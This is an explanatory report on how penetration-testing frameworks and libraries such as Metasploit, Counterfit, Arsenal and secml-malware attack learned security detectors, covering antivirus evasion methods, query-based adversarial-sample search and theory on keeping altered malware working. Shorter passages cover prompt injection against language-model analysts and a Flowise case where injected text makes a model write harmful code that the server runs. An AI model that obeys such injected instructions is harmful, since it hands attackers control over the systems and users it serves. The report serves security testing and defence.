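# Adversarial-sample modules in penetration-testing frameworks and what they show about attacks on AI-enabled defences

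## Learned detectors, adversarial samples and attack frameworks

A penetration-testing framework is software that collects attack techniques as interchangeable modules, which authorised testers can run against a system. Defences once worked mostly from rules and lists that people wrote. Many now rely at least partly on learned detectors, which are security products or components that classify material using a model trained on harmful and harmless examples.

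Some antivirus products use a trained model to classify unfamiliar files. A penetration tester checking whether such a product would stop an intruder might try to use a framework module to alter a malicious file until the model classifies it as harmless. Security researchers have been writing tools for this purpose since 2016. It is harder to establish whether deceiving the model would get the intruder past the product, because a product contains much more than one model.

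### Modules, exploits and emulation

The fullest definition in *Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evaluators imitating real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network, often with the same tools as actual attackers. A module is the unit of work in such a tool. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework*, the documentation of a widely used framework, defines it as software that performs a specific action, such as scanning or exploiting. An exploit module runs a sequence of commands against one vulnerability, and a payload module supplies the code that runs once the exploit has worked.

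This division lets a tester pair one author's exploit with another's payload and run both without knowing how either author developed the technique. Reproducing an attack from a research paper takes something like the researcher's skill, but once the attack is packaged as a module, anyone who can fill in the options can run it, provided the module has the access to the target that it requires.

Adversary emulation tests a defence by replaying the known behaviour of attackers. Rapid7 distinguishes it from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses within a defined scope, while emulation checks defences against a specific threat scenario. In the *Adversary Emulation Plans* from MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, the operators keep to the documented habits of one group, such as APT3, with some latitude in how they carry out each step. Many of the steps need no software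 flaw. In *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017), an imaginary intruder carries out much of the intrusion with tools already installed on the victim's Windows machine. MITRE automates such exercises with Caldera, a core system to which users add plug-ins.

A module that attacks a learned detector exploits no coding error that a vendor could patch, and it has no known behaviour to replay until somebody observes a criminal group using the technique. Microsoft's Counterfit and the Arsenal plug-in for Caldera nevertheless make attacks on AI systems available through frameworks. Arsenal draws its techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attackers' behaviour in ordinary networks. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS includes both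 observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, so an entry does not prove that criminals use the technique.

### One file through an endpoint product

An endpoint is a computer or other device on a network. Endpoint products combine antivirus scanning with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches what programs do and raises alerts or blocks the programs. The engines Microsoft lists for its Defender Antivirus give a fair picture of the layers. Checks that need little computation run first, and more demanding ones run later.

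Say a user downloads a malicious program that the antivirus vendor has never encountered. The antivirus product first checks the file against signatures, which are fixed patterns from known malware. This is the easiest layer for attackers to prepare for. Strom and colleagues point out that attackers test their tools against a range of antivirus products before using them. Next, hand-written heuristic rules check for resemblances to known threats, and light machine-learning models on the computer return a verdict within milliseconds. Some of these models are static, meaning they judge the file without running it. An emulator can also run the program in a simulated environment, where packed or encrypted code unpacks or decrypts itself.

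If the local engines reach no firm verdict, the client sends the file or a description of it to the vendor's cloud service. Larger models examine it there, and reputation services look up what is known about the file and the address it came from. The product can hold the file in the meantime and, according to Microsoft, releases or blocks it once the cloud service reaches a verdict. The cloud service may also detonate the file, which means running it in an isolated machine and passing its recorded behaviour to another model.

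If a program passes all these checks, behavioural monitoring follows the running process and any processes it starts, and blocks certain sequences of actions. The last layer is a human analyst, if the customer pays for one. Microsoft advises penetration testers to run one test without analysts and a separate one with them. This is sensible, because testers could not tell from a single combined result whether software or a person had stopped the attack.

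Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how an earlier version of these layers handled a real file. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded ransomware posing as a Flash update. The local client flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud service. Metadata-based models did not reach the confidence needed to block it, so the service requested the whole file. Within seconds, a neural network gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware, below the 90% required by default to block it. The ransomware ran on this machine and eight others. Meanwhile, the cloud service detonated its copy, and a second network that also used the recorded behaviour gave a probability of 90.7%. When a tenth customer encountered the file at 11:31, the product blocked it.

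The model in this case was right, but the product still let the file through because its score was below the detection threshold, the score at which a product acts. Vendors set this threshold high to limit the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that a detector wrongly flags. If a company's staff open a million harmless files in a month, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand interrupts them a thousand times. A high threshold also helps attackers, who only have to get the altered file to score below it, even if the file still looks suspicious to the model. Customers can adjust the threshold, however. Microsoft notes that a customer who accepted more false alarms could have blocked the same ransomware on the first score, so two organisations with the same product may get different results from the same attack.

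After defeating the first models, this ransomware reached nine machines in the fourteen minutes before the service recognised the file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Fourteen minutes may be enough for an intruder who needs one machine, but it is much less useful to someone spreading one identical file to thousands of people. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a campaign that the layered models blocked from the start, with over a thousand attempted infections in half an hour. Both accounts come from a vendor that chose which cases to publish, so they are better evidence of how the layers connect than of how often they work.

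Other defences also use learned detectors. Phishing filters judge e-mails or web pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a commercial filter in which several models examine a page's image and uncertain cases go to human analysts. Web application firewalls inspect the requests that reach a website, and some score them with a trained model as well as rules. Language-model analysts read alerts, logs or suspicious messages and draft an assessment. They are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in that material so that the model will treat it as an instruction. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, singles out threat-intelligence tools as exposed to prompt injection.

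### What makes a sample adversarial

An adversarial sample is an input altered so that a learned detector misjudges it while it still does what its author wants. The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues date early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters that researchers demonstrated in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute adversarial samples systematically. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. Changes to malware can be visible, as long as the file still runs.

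A model bases its verdict on numbers it computes from a file, which may represent, for example, how often certain byte patterns occur or which system functions the program calls. Researchers call the space of these numbers the feature space, and the real files, web pages and requests the problem space. An attacker looks for a change to the file that alters the numbers without changing how the program behaves. In *secml-malware*, a library of such attacks intended for penetration testing, Demetrio and Biggio (2021) give the simple example of adding bytes to the end of a Windows program. The operating system does not use these bytes when it loads the program, but a model that reads the whole file includes them in its calculation.

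Classical evasion, which predates learned detectors, means hiding malware from a defence by encoding, packing or similar means, without using any model's output. The resulting file may look much like an adversarial sample, since packing a program can also lower a model's score. The two differ in how the attacker chose the change, which often can't be determined from the file alone. An attacker who keeps repacking a program until an antivirus product stops flagging it is a borderline case, particularly if a learned component was flagging it.

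Poisoning and model theft are distinct from adversarial-sample attacks. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training, for instance by adding mislabelled examples to the data, so that the model makes the errors the attacker wants. In an adversarial-sample attack, the attacker changes only the model's input. In model theft, or extraction, the attacker tries to obtain the model's internal details. This does not by itself get malware past a detector, although a stolen or imitated model is convenient for practising evasion.

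### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can calculate directly how the score would respond to a small change in each input number, and so which changes to try first. Outsiders rarely know this much about a commercial product, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst attacker it could face. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Other attackers have varying degrees of partial knowledge, such as knowing which features a detector computes but not how it weighs them.

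Black-box attackers depend on queries, each of which submits one sample to the detector to learn its score or label. A score gives the attacker far more guidance than a label. If a change moves a file's score from 0.97 to 0.93, the attacker knows that it helped and can build on it, whereas a label would stay at "malicious" until the score crossed the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a figure for machine-learning classifiers in general and not for security products. If a product uploads suspicious files to its maker, each query may also give the defender a copy of the attack.

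An attacker can instead train a surrogate model that imitates the detector, make adversarial samples using full knowledge of the surrogate, and then try them on the real target. Researchers call it transfer when the samples also fool the target. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but it isn't guaranteed for a given pair of models. A surrogate of one static model also doesn't let the attacker test samples against reputation checks, detonation or behavioural monitoring.

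### Counting successes

Most experiments in this field report an evasion rate, which is the share of initially detected samples that the detector accepts after they are altered. The formula in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) divides the number of misclassified files by the number submitted, after discarding any that the detector had misjudged before alteration. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) applies the same rule to antivirus products. Without this exclusion, the rate would count the detector's ordinary misses as successful evasions.

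Neither formula asks whether the altered file still works. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) warns that changing a single byte can break a program and concludes that most attacks still failed to preserve function. Take 100 malicious files, all of which a detector caught before alteration, and suppose that the experiment ends like this:

| After alteration | Still runs | No longer runs | Total |
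|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Detector still catches | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Counting every accepted file gives an evasion rate of 90 out of 100. Counting the broken files as failures lowers the rate to 45 out of 100, which is the figure that matters to an attacker, who gains nothing from a program that will not start. If a researcher removes the broken files from the experiment, the rate is 45 out of 50, which is 90% again.

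Published work uses all of these conventions or close variants. *PhantomCall* (2026) reports the share of samples that evade detection and the share of those successes that keep their original behaviour. Multiplying the two gives the stricter rate, as 90% times 50% gives 45% in the example. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports on 6,037 samples, all confirmed to be functional after alteration. It excludes the non-functional samples, which made up more than 90% of the original dataset. This is a legitimate design for studying the detector, but an attacker cannot use the resulting rate to estimate how many files from an ordinary collection would survive the process.

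The attack may not have caused all of the breakage. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), a study of Android malware, only 90% of the malicious apps worked before they were altered. The reliable way to check whether an altered file still works is to run it in an isolated machine and compare its behaviour with the original's, but the 2021 survey calls doing this for every sample unrealistic. An evasion rate reported without a denominator or a test of whether the samples still work is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the attack achieved against that detector.

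### The kinds of evidence

Code and documentation show what a module does and what access it assumes, but not whether it works against a given target. Theory can identify conditions under which working adversarial samples must exist, without showing how much effort it takes to find one. Evasion rates come from laboratory experiments, mostly on research models tested in isolation. Tests on commercial products are closer to the real target, though each result applies to one version and one configuration. A competition result or a disclosed bypass proves that skilled people evaded a system at least once. Only field observation is direct evidence of what criminals do, and it misses attacks that nobody noticed. Surveys miss those attacks too, because they record what the people who build and run these systems have encountered and what they worry about.

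## What the frameworks contain, from their code and documentation

In June 2016 the security researcher Clarence Chio opened a public code repository for deep-pwning, a tool with the tagline "Metasploit for machine learning". ("To pwn" is hackers' slang for taking control of a system.) DEF CON's *Machine Duping 101* (2016), the abstract of a talk at the hacker conference that August, promised a tool that would generate adversarial content for arbitrary machine-learning systems. The abstract does not name the tool, but N0where's *Metasploit for Machine Learning* (2016), a notice posted two days after the talk, links deep-pwning to the same conference.

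The demonstrations concentrated on image recognition. According to the abstract, any patient attacker "with a good understanding of the system" could fool most deep-learning systems. A blog post with the same title as the notice, *Metasploit for Machine Learning*, quotes a bolder claim from the tool's README, the introductory file in its repository, that any motivated attacker can bypass any machine-learning system, given enough information and time. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell a defender much, because the owner of a deployed detector tries to deny attackers both. The authors also warned in the README that deep-pwning was nowhere close to mature or complete, and invited others to extend it until it became the standard toolkit for testing such models.

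A Metasploit exploit module contains the steps for exploiting a flaw its author has already found, and it repeats them on any machine running the vulnerable version. An adversarial-sample module usually contains only a search method, a difference that the comparison with Metasploit obscures and that affects all the later tools too. Each time a tester runs the module, it has to find a change that fools a particular model on a particular input, and it needs the model's responses to guide the search. A tester who can't obtain those responses has to search against a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers to the target.

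### Metasploit's evasion modules

Metasploit's developers added a module type called "evasion" in October 2018. Rapid7's *Evasion Modules in MSF5* (2018) states that its purpose is to let developers build programs specifically to evade antivirus software, so the name alone does not show that the framework produces adversarial samples. Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploit's First Evasion Modules* adds that the team had studied common antivirus products since early 2018 and hoped that publishing the techniques would help defenders anticipate them.

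An evasion module produces a file, and its target is the detection software rather than a vulnerable program. Chen (2018), in *Encapsulating Antivirus (AV) Evasion Techniques in Metasploit Framework*, describes three techniques that the first module combines:

- **Randomised code.** A compiler builds the program afresh each time and mixes in small pieces of harmless code. With enough random code, every file is unique, so a fixed signature for one file will not match the next.
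- **Encryption.** The module encrypts the payload, and the finished program decrypts it in memory. Metasploit's payloads were so well known that many antivirus products flagged a test program that contained one and never ran it.
- **Anti-emulation.** Chen's team examined the emulator in Microsoft's Defender and found that it did not imitate Windows perfectly. A program that checks for such a discrepancy can keep its malicious part inactive while the emulator is watching.

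All three are classical evasion. The module compiles a file and saves it, but never submits it to a detector, so it has no score with which to improve the file or check whether the random code helped. Chen lists heuristic, behavioural and cloud-based detection among the obstacles attackers face, but does not mention trained models.

While developing the module, the researchers noticed from Defender's verdicts that it reacted only to certain operations, and Chen advises other developers on which kinds of code tend to make detection more likely. The researchers built their conclusions into the module, which makes it closer to an ordinary exploit module, which also stores what its author discovered. The module can therefore go out of date when the vendor changes Defender, and Chen claimed only that the example evaded Defender as of the paper's publication.

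Microsoft was using neural networks in Defender's cloud service by October 2017, according to its account of the ransomware that posed as a Flash update. A file that got past Defender a year later might therefore also have got past a learned detector, without its author intending to. Chen does not say whether the cloud service was on during the test, so it is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

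The kinds of modules have changed little since then. The file list for the Metasploit package in T2 Linux, an operating-system project, includes nine evasion modules for Windows. Two are named after Defender and correspond to the 2018 modules. Five concern AppLocker, a Windows feature that lets administrators control which programs may run. One of these, according to Rapid7's *On the correct list* (2019), runs the payload through programs that Microsoft has signed, and should work unless an administrator has explicitly blocked those programs. AppLocker enforces rules that people write, so it has no model for an adversarial sample to fool. The other two modules are named after techniques for tampering with running processes.

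T2 labels its package as version 6.4.142, but the file list seems to be older, because it contains none of the three Linux evasion modules that Rapid7 added in early 2026. Rapid7 announced the first, for arm64 processors, in *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/27/2026* (2026), and versions for two other processor types followed in the next two weeks (Rapid7, 2026; Rapid7, *Metasploit Wrap-Up 03/13/2026*, 2026). The arm64 module encrypts a program, runs it from memory without saving the decrypted program as a file, and uses delays to avoid detection.

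None of the twelve evasion modules has a name or published description that refers to a trained model, a score or a query. For most of the Windows modules, the only evidence is the file name, which is a weak guide to what the code does. Still, nothing in the list suggests that Metasploit generates adversarial samples, and the modules with fuller descriptions clearly use classical evasion.

Rapid7's other recent work on evasion follows the same pattern. Its *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* describes leaving less for memory scanners to find, removing recognisable text from Metasploit's remote-control program, and running Linux payloads without writing them to disk. Its *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) describes new profiles that change how that program's web traffic looks. These changes could affect a learned detector that relies on the same traces, but the developers chose them without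 using any model's output.

### Ordinary flaws in AI software

Metasploit contains modules that attack AI software, which someone searching quickly could mistake for attacks on models. Its release of 27 February 2026 included an exploit for Ollama, a program that people use to run language models on their own computers. Ollama failed to check file paths properly when it downloaded a model, a mistake that could also occur in other software that downloads files. An attacker could use it to write files outside the intended folder and then make Ollama load one of them.

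More such modules followed that summer. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026), from the end of August, lists exploits for Flowise and Langflow, two tools for building applications around language models. A release two weeks earlier included another Langflow exploit and one for the dashboard of Ray, which distributes machine-learning work across many computers. Each lets an attacker run code on the server. The late-August exploits apply to stated ranges of versions, as exploits for coding errors normally do.

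A Flowise module from July is more interesting because it involves the model's behaviour. Rapid7's *Metasploit Pro Version 5.1.0-2026073001 Release Notes* (2026) explains that a feature for analysing spreadsheet-like files uses a language model to write Python code and then runs it without isolating it properly. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write harmful code. The model follows an instruction it should have ignored, but the attacker gains control of the server only because Flowise runs whatever the model writes. Flowise's developers could prevent this by isolating the code, even if the model remained just as easy to mislead.

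None of these programs is a learned detector. A company that runs Ollama or Flowise has good reason to test for the flaws, but a successful test would not show whether its antivirus software can recognise altered malware.

### Libraries that do search for adversarial samples

The software that generates adversarial samples was developed mostly outside the general frameworks. In 2018 IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of published attacks and defences that includes methods for evasion, poisoning and model theft. IBM later handed it to the Linux Foundation. ART gives researchers a common way to connect an attack to a model, so they don't have to rewrite the attack for every experiment. Most of its evasion attacks treat the input as an array of numbers. This works for photographs, because pixels can take almost any value and still form a picture, but changing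 a program's bytes in the same way will probably make it crash.

In 2019 researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel presented MLsploit, a web-based system for testing attacks and defences on machine-learning models and comparing the results. Its modules covered image classifiers as well as Android and Linux malware. The malware modules brought MLsploit closer than deep-pwning to the products security teams buy, but its makers designed it for experiments with research models and didn't offer it as a way to attack a company's installed defences.

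The library secml-malware, which Demetrio and Biggio described in 2021, restricts its search to changes that usually leave a Windows program working. Some of its attacks need full knowledge of a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, while others need only the detector's output. ToucanStrike adds a command line to the library, so a tester can load a detector, choose an attack and run it without writing a program. Of all the tools here, these two come closest to an adversarial-sample module for malware detectors, but users still have to supply the detector or connect the library to one that returns usable output.

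### Counterfit

Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021. It began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one of the company's own AI models, which Microsoft then turned into a general tool. Counterfit wraps ART and TextAttack, a library for altering text, in commands and terms that Metasploit users will recognise, and adds few new attacks. A tester can also scan several models in one run and repeat the scan later to see whether they have improved.

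Microsoft reported that its AI red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, routinely used Counterfit against production AI services. Because the team works for the company that owns the models, it can arrange access to them and send many queries without having its account blocked. An outsider attacking the same service would have neither advantage.

In December 2021, Microsoft announced a much larger version. It added white-box attacks to the existing query-based ones, along with methods for stealing a model or inferring facts about its training data. It also included AugLy, a library of everyday edits such as blurring a photograph. Microsoft stated that the new attacks supported models that take web pages (HTML) or Windows programs as input, which is the change most relevant to security products.

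The current README gives a narrower picture. In Microsoft's *Counterfit*, the example targets accept only text, images or tables of numbers:

| Input | Example targets | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Film reviews | 19 |
| Images | Digits (two models), satellite pictures | 50, of which 31 are everyday edits |
| Tables | Credit fraud, balancing a pole on a cart (two versions) | 13 |

The fraud model is a kind of defence, but the list has no malware classifier, phishing filter or web application firewall. The repository may contain code for web pages and Windows programs, but a new user who follows the documentation will start with film reviews and satellite pictures, and will have to write the code that connects to a security product without an example to copy.

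### A run from start to finish

A Counterfit run begins with a target, a short piece of code that connects the tool to a model. The code has to load sample inputs, pass inputs to the model and return a score for each possible class. The tester then picks an attack that works on that type of input. The attack generates an altered sample, Counterfit passes it to the target, and the attack uses the returned scores to compute its next change. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit. Counterfit keeps a log that the model's developers can study afterwards.

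*Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes one practitioner's attempt to make an image classifier mistake a plush rabbit for a husky. He had already trained the classifier to recognise pictures of huskies. Before the attack, it scored the rabbit 0.02 for "husky" and 0.98 for "not husky".

He chose an attack called HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's label. The attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label, often random noise, and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label would change. There it tries many small random variations to estimate which direction leads most directly back into the region where the model gives the wrong label. It takes a step in that direction, moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats. If the attack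 succeeds, the final picture looks like the rabbit but the model still labels it a husky.

The author found the tool easy to use and got a result quickly, but the attack strongly and visibly distorted the rabbit. He expected different options to give a better result. Some of the other ART attacks crashed, and he also hit errors with image dimensions, which can require changes to Counterfit's own code. The post describes a single picture, so it offers no evasion rate, but it shows that someone who already understood both security and machine learning could get from installation to a result in a weekend.

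This was much easier because he had the model file on the same machine and called it directly. He left an attack on the classifier's web service for a later post. HopSkipJump's default limits allowed up to 50 rounds, each with up to 1,000 evaluations to estimate the direction of the step, for a maximum of 50,000 queries per picture. On a local copy these queries took only computing time, but a commercial service could charge for them, slow them down or detect them.

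HopSkipJump also shows why an attack on pictures does not carry over easily to malware. Blending a picture of noise with a picture of a rabbit produces another picture that the model can classify, but blending the bytes of two programs usually does not produce a working program. A tester could instead give one of Counterfit's attacks on tabular data the numbers that a malware detector computes from a file. The attack might find numbers that the detector accepts, but the tester would then have to build a malicious program that produces them, and such a program may not exist.

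Microsoft's launch announcement touches on this difficulty, quoting Matilda Rhode, a cybersecurity researcher at Airbus, on the importance of understanding "where feature space attacks can be realized in the problem space". Counterfit's loop doesn't determine this. It optimises what the target returns, so any check that the altered sample still works has to come from the attack or from the code the tester writes for the target.

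### Arsenal and the missing endpoint

Arsenal, which Microsoft and MITRE announced in March 2023, connects Counterfit to MITRE's Caldera. MITRE (2023) presented it as a way for security staff without a deep background in machine learning to emulate attacks on systems that use it. Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, argued that existing tools were better suited to research on specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats a system would face within a company's network.

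In Caldera, an "ability" is one scripted action, and a "fact" is a piece of information that one ability collects for another to use. MITRE's *Arsenal* lists abilities that, taken together, make up an intrusion like this:

1. The simulated intruder looks for computers in use on the network and for the services they offer.
2. It looks for TorchServe, a program that makes a trained model available to other computers, and records which models it finds.
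3. It gains access to TorchServe's prediction endpoint, the network address that accepts an input and returns the model's output.
4. Arsenal takes this address from the stored facts, builds a Counterfit target around it and runs the chosen attack.

Only the last step involves adversarial samples, and it depends on the address from the step before. The earlier steps are ordinary network reconnaissance that draws on some knowledge of machine-learning software. Other abilities search for models saved in the format of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and gather them in one place. MITRE also provides a ready-made adversary that steals a model file. An intruder with a copy of the model could practise attacks on it without sending the victim any further queries.

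Arsenal comes with tools for building practice targets, such as deliberately vulnerable environments and storage servers that imitate a victim's. A team can run the whole exercise against systems it has set up itself. This makes sense for training, but success there is weak evidence about a real company's network. MITRE also described the first set of adversary profiles as limited in number and based on public information.

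The organisation in this scenario is defending its own model, perhaps one that detects fraudulent payments. Its antivirus vendor, by contrast, trains the antivirus models and places them inside the product or its cloud service, where the customer normally has no TorchServe address to query. Desktop products seldom offer the kind of prediction endpoint that Counterfit and Arsenal expect. The user sees whether the product blocked the file, and perhaps the name of a threat, but rarely the model's score.

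A tester could build a substitute by writing target code that copies each sample to an isolated machine running the product, waits, checks whether the file is still there, and reports "accepted" or "blocked". If each check took ten seconds, the 50,000 queries that HopSkipJump's default limits allow would take almost six days for a single sample. An attack that needed fewer queries would finish sooner, but the tester still wouldn't know whether a trained model, a signature or a reputation check had produced the verdict.

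Other defences are easier to query from outside. A web application firewall has to handle requests from strangers, and a sender can often tell from the response whether the firewall blocked the request. That gives an attacker a label for each attempt, though usually no score. The same tool may therefore be much more likely to work against one kind of defence than another, even if their models are equally easy to fool.

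### Which tools are still active

Repository records suggest that work on the two best-known dedicated frameworks had slowed or stopped by 2023. As of October 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed March 2023 as the date of the last change to deep-pwning. That change could have been as small as a corrected link, so the date doesn't show that the project was under active development for seven years. As of March 2025, the index listed October 2023 as the date of the last change to Counterfit, which had 24 open issues. Neither record would show work done after the index last checked the repository.

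In its README, Microsoft tells users to set up Counterfit with Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024. Old research code often still runs after its Python version loses support, but every dependency that drops that version makes installation harder and some of the wrapped attacks more likely to fail.

Arsenal has the same problem, because it requires Counterfit to create and run its attacks. The list of abilities in MITRE's README is dated June 2023, and the README describes Arsenal as "not yet a default CALDERA plugin". A security team that installs Caldera therefore has to add the plug-in separately to get adversarial-sample attacks. The README specifies Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04, two versions of Linux whose standard support ended in 2023 and 2025.

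Metasploit is much more active. Rapid7 counted 139 new modules and 66 contributors in 2025, and 422 new modules over the two years before version 6.5 came out in July 2026. Metasploit has plenty of volunteers and the most users who could benefit from an adversarial-sample module, yet its known evasion modules still rely on encryption and similar methods. This gives some reason to doubt that adversarial samples will become a routine part of penetration testing. One plausible reason for their absence is that classical evasion takes less work. If an encrypted program gets past the security product, the tester doesn't need it to fool a trained model as well.

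Much of the work on dedicated tools has moved to language models. When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it explained that Counterfit remained useful for traditional models but did not meet its needs for generative ones. PyRIT sends prompts to a language model, can rewrite them and scores the replies. garak, a scanner now maintained by NVIDIA, runs collections of prompts designed to provoke particular failures, such as leaking data or obeying an injected instruction. Its developers compare it to Metasploit, as Chio did with deep-pwning.

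Both tools could help test a language-model analyst that reads alerts or suspicious e-mails. The tester would need to place the injected text where the analyst will read it, for example in a log entry, and then judge whether the resulting assessment was wrong. Neither tool solves the older problem of changing a malicious program so that it still runs but a malware classifier accepts it.

Training courses still cover attacks on classifiers. NVIDIA offers a course on adversarial machine learning, and the training company Hack The Box includes modules on AI evasion in its course for people who want to attack AI systems professionally. These courses may matter more than another framework, since the hardest part of a test is often connecting the attack to the target and checking the result. However, they use models that the provider has prepared, so students don't have to work out how to reach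 a vendor's detector.

### Use and success

In December 2021 Microsoft wrote that organisations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded and explored" Counterfit. By March 2025 the project had 842 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Both measures include students and people who never ran the tool, as well as professional testers. Microsoft made the most specific claim of use, about its own AI red team, but did not publish how many services the team tested or how many of the attacks worked.

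There is just as little information on success against security products. The documentation of Counterfit and Arsenal gives no evasion rate for a commercial detector. Chen claims success against Defender, but the module uses classical evasion, and Chen doesn't give the number of files tried or Defender's settings at the time.

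## What theory requires of a working adversarial sample

An attacker can change a photograph's pixels almost freely, because any set of brightness values still forms a picture. A program's bytes also range from 0 to 255, but they work more like letters than levels of brightness, so byte 65 is no more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200. Changing a byte can replace one instruction with another, or make Windows read the wrong part of the file when it loads the program.

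### Four constraints on the altered file

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) identified four types of constraint that an attack must satisfy when it has to produce a real object, such as a program, PDF or web script, and not just a set of numbers. Researchers still use these four types, for instance in *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and strengthening malware detectors.

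*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make automatically. An attacker with a compiled program but not its source code can often add material to it, but removing or rewriting parts is much riskier.

*Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if both pass the same set of tests. A claim that an attack preserves behaviour is therefore only as reliable as the tests used. For their own attack on Android apps, they added code that never runs, then installed and started the altered apps on an emulator. They call this a smoke test, which shows only that the app is not fundamentally broken.

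In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests have led researchers to overstate their success. Malicious code on a phone often runs in the background, so it can fail while the app still opens normally. Their own test puts the original and altered apps through the same interactions on a physical phone, then compares the logs and the system functions each app calls. They avoided emulators partly because much modern malware detects them and behaves differently. This stricter test still covers only the behaviour those interactions trigger.

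*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person examining it. Researchers usually have to ask people to judge this, because it is hard to measure automatically. Plausibility matters less for malware than for photographs, since often nobody looks at a file that the software has accepted. It becomes important when a product sends uncertain cases to an analyst.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means the change survives whatever the defender does to the input before it reaches the model, such as compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program. One early attack on Android detectors added entries to the manifest, the file that lists the permissions an app requests. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could find and discard permissions the app never uses.

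In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) leave the fourth constraint out of their framework for attacks on Windows detectors, because a defender must know about a manipulation before they can remove it. This is reasonable for an attack that nobody has seen before, but less convincing for a module in a public penetration-testing framework, where the defender can read the code and work out what to remove.

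### An invented detector

A toy example makes these constraints easier to see. Suppose a detector counts two things in a program. Suspicious imports are system functions that malware often asks Windows to supply, and benign strings are pieces of text common in harmless software. The detector computes:

score = 1.5 × suspicious imports − 0.25 × benign strings − 1

A positive score means malicious, and the detector accepts a file only if its score is below zero. A malicious program with two suspicious imports and no benign strings scores 3 − 1 = 2. The attacker has these options:

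| Change | Imports | Strings | Score | Detector | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | Blocks | Works |
| Remove one import | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Blocks | Broken |
| Remove both imports | 0 | 0 | −1 | Accepts | Broken |
| Add eight strings | 2 | 8 | 0 | Blocks | Works |
| Add nine strings | 2 | 9 | −0.25 | Accepts | Works |

The attacker has to add nine strings rather than remove imports, because the program needs the functions it imports. Removing one import would lower the score as much as adding six strings, so a tool that chose changes by score alone would recommend removing imports.

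### From numbers back to a file

A search can also return counts that no program could have. If it treats both counts as continuous, it might stop at 0.6 imports and no strings, which scores −0.1. Even possible counts, such as two imports and nine strings, don't determine what the attacker should write, because countless different programs share them.

Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The feature mapping, φ (phi), turns a file into numbers, and the attacker wants to reverse it. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) explains that for models of program code the mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable. The attacker cannot recover a file from its numbers. Nor can they calculate how the numbers would respond to a very small change in the file, because a program can only change in discrete steps. An image classifier's mapping isn't invertible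 either, but it is differentiable, so the attacker can trace the desired change back to the pixels.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when a working adversarial object exists. The first is that an altered file can succeed only if some permitted change to its feature values fools the model. One failed search does not prove that no such change exists, because a better search might find one. Counterfit's attacks on tabular data can at best show that this necessary condition is met.

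The second result gives a sufficient condition. A working adversarial object exists if a change to the numbers fools the model and the attacker has a valid way to make every permitted change to the numbers. Images nearly meet this condition, but programs usually don't. An attacker may still control a few features of a program exactly, such as the number of strings in the toy example, and can restrict the search to those.

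Changing a real program also tends to alter features that the attacker meant to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as:

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Here z′ is the altered program, x is the list of the original program's features, δ (delta) is the change the attacker wanted, and η (eta) is the side effect. Suppose the code that holds the nine new strings needs one more suspicious import to work. The program then has three imports instead of the intended two, and it scores 1.25 instead of −0.25. The attacker would now need fifteen strings. If every string brought an import with it, each addition would raise the score by 1.25, so the attack could never work.

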